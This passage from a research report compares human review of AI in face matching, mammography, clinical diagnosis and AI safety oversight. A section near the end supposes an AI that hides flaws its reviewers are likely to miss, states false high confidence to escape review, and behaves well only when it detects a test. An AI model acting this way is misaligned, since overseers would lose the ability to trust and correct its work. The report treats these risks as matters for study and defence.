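SWGDE goes further on reasons, asking reviewers to document their observations. None of the rules in the table requires an agency to use hidden test searches to measure how often its reviewers accept a lookalike when the culprit is missing from the list. In the example with one reviewer, where the culprit is in the database in a tenth of searches, reducing that rate from 10 to 1 percent would raise the share of matches that are correct from 50 to 91 percent.

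## What carries over to expert review of AI in other fields

Face comparison has four properties that make a reviewer's contribution easy to measure. Researchers know whether each pair of photographs shows one person or two, the reviewer and the machine judge the same pairs, both can answer on a scale, and an agency can test its reviewers before giving them real cases. The face results are a weaker guide in fields that lack these properties.

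| Condition | Medical imaging | Clinical advice from language models | Long AI-written work, such as code or research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knows the right answer | Often, after a biopsy or long follow-up | In written test cases, less often in practice | Only for parts that a test can check |
| Person and machine do the same task | Nearly | In written test cases | No, the machine writes and the person checks |
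| Both give graded answers | Yes | Partly, as ranked lists or stated confidence | Rarely for the whole work |
| Employers can score skill beforehand | Yes, with enough cases | Yes, on test cases | Only with known or planted errors |

### The right answer and the task

Mammography is the field closest to face comparison. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area is cancer, but women whose scans look normal don't get biopsies. For them, researchers wait for interval cancers, which are found between two rounds of screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports an AUC of 0.928 for one AI program when interval cancers are counted along with those found at screening. The program gave its highest risk score to 44.5 percent of the interval cancers, which radiologists had not detected at screening, so the program and radiologists probably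 make partly different mistakes.

For clinical advice, researchers mostly use vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients, each paired with a diagnosis that experts have agreed on. Even so, 34 percent of the cases used in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) had several correct diagnoses. A vignette also supplies the symptoms and test results, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

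Long AI-written work resembles face comparison the least. A program can pass all its tests and still have a security flaw, and an error in a research paper may stay hidden for years. One remedy is to check the work in small pieces. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI judge single sentences from a chatbot's answers, because reliable labels were easier to collect for sentences than for whole answers.

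But reviewers can see some flaws only by looking at the material as a whole. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a model to break conversations into smaller questions to help people detect deception. The questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and never about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. This help did not improve people's accuracy on any of the three deception tasks.

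### Graded answers and known skill

The mammography program gives each scan a score from 1 to 10, which an agency can combine with a radiologist's rating. Language models can also give a confidence score, but it may be uninformative. Xu and colleagues found that on deception tasks, a model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A single grade for a long program or paper would also not show where the problem is, so a reviewer would have to grade each function or claim.

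Scoring a radiologist takes many cases because cancer is rare. At about six cancers per 1,000 women, 5,000 scans would contain only 30. A test with extra cancers would need fewer scans, but people may judge differently when cancers are common, as they did in face tests when different-person pairs were common. Zöller and colleagues had a similar problem because each doctor had diagnosed only a few vignettes, so they gave all the doctors the same weight.

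A reviewer's agreement with other reviewers can serve as a rough substitute for a record of past accuracy when none exists. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues showed that in yes-or-no decisions, people who agree more often with others tend to be more accurate. The method would fail on cases that fool nearly everyone, because the few people who got them right would look like the worst judges.

### Pooling doctors' judgments

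In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues studied when a group of doctors is more accurate than its best member. They used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*. They combined these by taking either the majority's answer or the most confident doctor's. Groups could beat their best member only when the doctors were about equally accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, the best doctor alone did better than a group of any size.

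Phillips and colleagues found the same pattern among people comparing faces. Across all 2,628 pairs of participants in the 2014 test, the benefit of averaging fell as the gap in accuracy grew, with a correlation of −0.74. Two people who were both poor at the task could still benefit from averaging if their accuracy was similar.

The proximal accuracy rule seems to apply beyond faces, although the acceptable accuracy gap probably differs from task to task. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same result for X-rays and MRI scans of the lower back. It recommends pooling readers' decisions when nobody knows how accurate each reader is, because a group at least beats its average member.

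Zöller and colleagues extended pooling to AI. Doctors had written 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for 2,133 vignettes, and five language models produced lists for the same cases. Each diagnosis earned points for its place on a list (one for first, a half for second, a third for third), weighted by the accuracy of the doctor or model that listed it. The five models together outperformed 85 percent of the doctors, but adding a single doctor improved the results. Individual models left out the right diagnosis in 34 to 54 percent of cases, and a doctor had listed it in 30 to 38 percent of those.

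Weaker judges may be more useful here than in face comparison because there are many possible diagnoses. Two judges who are wrong about a pair of faces always give the same wrong answer, but two who are wrong about a patient can name different diseases, so their errors reinforce each other less often. The models tested, including GPT-4, were also much weaker than current ones. Doctors improved the weakest models the most, so they would probably add less to today's models.

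### Clinicians who see the AI's answer

Hospitals rarely pool judgments in this way. More often, a clinician sees the AI's output and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the main meta-analysis of human-AI combinations. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. In more than 95 percent of the systems it covers, a person saw the AI's output and then decided.

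| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks. For photographs of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. For fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one system. Still, the averages are consistent with the face matching studies that Kokje and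 colleagues reviewed, in which people with AI advice never did better than the AI alone.

Several medical trials have since reported results. MASAI, the largest, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, in both cases using the software's output as an aid. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

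*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two other randomized trials. In one, software highlighted possible growths during colonoscopies of 685 patients. In the other, 50 doctors, half with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult vignettes. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians and a customized GPT model each assessed a case, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Some clinicians saw the model's opinion before giving their own, and others afterwards.

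| Trial and measure | When clinicians saw the AI's answer | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, share of cancers found at screening | While reading | 73.8% | 80.5% | Not tested |
| Colonoscopy, patients with a growth found | During the examination | 40.4% | 54.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-4, score for diagnostic reasoning | Whenever they asked | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, accuracy | Before their own assessment | 75% | 85% | 90% |
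| *From Tool to Teammate*, accuracy | After their own assessment | 75% | 82% | 90% |

The MASAI result is strong evidence that this way of using AI helps a screening program. Radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, as specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Their reading workload fell by 44 percent. By the trial's criterion, interval cancers were no more common than under standard reading. Both MASAI and the colonoscopy trial show that AI improved clinicians' results, but neither had a group that relied on the AI alone, so they don't show whether clinicians improved the AI's results.

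In both trials that measured the AI alone, it scored highest, though its lead over the clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* was not statistically significant. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with images because a doctor can quickly look at a highlighted spot, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of these trials tested that explanation.

Screening programs can also hide the AI's answer from the initial readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the scan went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This procedure did better than conventional reading.

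Hiding the AI's answer protects radiologists from its errors, which can be very persuasive. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real software, so the drop in a clinic could be smaller. In another study, ten British readers found 71 percent of a set of cancers without AI, but 39 percent when the AI had failed to mark them.

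These results give less reason to hope that expertise would protect face examiners from a machine's wrong answers. Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced got most of these mammograms wrong.

### When the machine is better than every reviewer

A reviewer who is much weaker than the machine can still notice some of its errors. Whether this improves the results depends on what happens when they disagree. In the face experiment by Carragher and colleagues, the machine was 95 percent accurate. The 160 American participants caught about 56 percent of its errors and overruled about 7 percent of its right answers. At those rates, they would disagree with the machine on about 95 of 1,000 face pairs, and it would be wrong on 28 of those.

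| After a disagreement | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| The machine's answer stands | 95% |
| The reviewer's answer replaces it | 91% |
| Better evidence settles the case | 98% |

The same reviewers lower accuracy if they make the final decision but raise it if their objections only prompt a closer look. The 95 pairs they objected to included 28 machine errors, while 95 pairs chosen at random would include about five. If the machine were 99.9 percent accurate and the rates at which reviewers object to right and wrong answers did not change, only about one objection in 125 would be justified. If reviewers object to right answers as often as to wrong ones, their objections give no information about whether the machine is wrong.

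The closer look also requires evidence that is more reliable than the machine. A detective might have a payment record, a doctor a biopsy, and a programmer a test that makes the program crash. Without such evidence, nobody can tell when to side with the reviewer over the machine.

Averaging also stops helping when the reviewer's AUC is too far below the machine's. On the 84-pair face test, this happens at a gap of about 0.09, and with a nearly perfect machine it happens at a much smaller gap.

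An AI that is more accurate than human reviewers overall may still be less accurate on some cases, and human review is most useful there. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker that judged 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly, while the majority answer of human raters was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human answer was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using the human answer only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

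The raters' accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when they could also see the AI's search results and quotations but not its conclusion. Raters who saw the AI's conclusion and confidence relied on them too much. Evidence alone stopped improving accuracy once the raters had more practice, so the best form of help changed over time.

### Overseeing advanced AI

Researchers call this work amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. The success with fact-checking has been hard to repeat on other tasks. Xu and colleagues tested 1,886 questions on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to deception. On the questions used to test ways of combining AI and human answers, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time and the majority vote of lay raters 49.9 percent. The best combination was right 69.3 percent of the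 time, a gain too small for the study to confirm.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the AI's confidence was not a reliable way to identify those questions. Experts might have added more, particularly on the science questions.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks on which people and AI were closer in ability. They reviewed more than forty existing tests and kept eight, with 3,957 questions on topics such as lies by AI systems and unsafe plans. They often rejected tests because AI was already nearly perfect on them or because their answer keys were unreliable. The study had 416 participants, and the majority answer of three raters counted as the human judgment.

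Some raters saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with short reasons. Others worked through smaller questions that Google's Gemini had prepared and mostly answered in advance. The assisted figures in the last row follow from the published rates:

| | Sonnet, raters unassisted | Sonnet, raters assisted | Gemini, raters unassisted | Gemini, raters assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
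| Raters right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Raters right when the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Highest possible joint accuracy | 78% | 72% | 77% | 71% |

The last row applies only if someone always knows whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. Assistance hardly changed how often people were right, but it made their errors more like the AI's, so there was less to gain from combining their answers with the AI's. On detailed unsafe plans, however, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and to 84.9 percent with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of assistance, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

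They also found no reliable way to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the person and the AI.

Replacing the person with a second AI would not solve this. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a model and the human raters. Xu and colleagues also found that people spotted suspicious behavior that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage within routine technical work.

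### When the machine might mislead its reviewer

In all three oversight studies, the AI helped people check something else and had no evident reason to mislead them. That differs from a system that aims to get its own work approved, or that has learned to produce work that people approve. Shi and colleagues warn that training on human judgments can reward behavior that "looks good" without being good. This can happen even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone.

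Averaging and human review both depend on errors being independent of what the reviewer is likely to miss. Suppose an expert catches 90 percent of the flaws in a program. An accidental flaw then has a 10 percent chance of getting through. But if a system can choose among twenty possible flaws and predict which ones the expert would overlook, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A face search creates a milder form of this problem because it selects lookalikes, though not to deceive.

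The expert's past test results would then give false reassurance, because they measure how well the expert catches accidental errors. A misleading system could also report high confidence in a bad answer, which nobody would review if the agency sends only low-confidence cases to people. And a system that could distinguish tests from real work could give misleading answers only in real work.

No face comparison experiment measures how reviewers cope with a system that hides its flaws. An agency could get closer by having a separate team plant flaws it expects reviewers to miss, and by having reviewers check a random sample of the system's work, regardless of the system's confidence. Neither would show how reviewers perform against a system that hides flaws better than the team does.

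### Practices that transfer

Testing reviewers on cases with known answers is the practice with the strongest support. Face examiners' scores varied widely, and Kurvers and colleagues found that a group's success depends on its members' accuracy. An employer should test the AI too. Sánchez describes a sepsis-prediction program that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

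People also need retesting without AI, since their skills may decline. At four Polish centers, doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4 percent during the three months afterwards, though other changes at the centers could explain the drop. For long AI-written work, such tests rely on planted errors, and poorly chosen errors make the tests less useful.

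ScreenTrustCAD shows that having clinicians judge first, without seeing the AI's answer, can work in screening. It is less clear that judging first improves the clinician's own final answer. *From Tool to Teammate* found no significant difference between judging before and after seeing the AI's answer, and MASAI succeeded with clinicians able to see the AI's output. Judging first also takes time, which matters most for long documents.

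Graded answers help only if answers given with higher confidence are more likely to be right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An agency should measure how well confidence predicts accuracy for each kind of task before using it to decide what people review.

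Employers can also select reviewers by their scores, using cutoffs set for their own task and machine. For long AI-written work, overall accuracy may be the wrong criterion, because a reviewer who finds only a few flaws could be more useful than a more accurate one if the machine and other reviewers miss those flaws.

Written reasons have the weakest evidence for improving accuracy, so the case for keeping them is that they let others challenge and audit decisions. A hospital that records each decision, its reasons and the outcome can tell that most sepsis alerts are false, which a doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot. Such records may soon matter in court. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A note written before the doctor saw the AI's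 advice could show whether the advice changed the decision.
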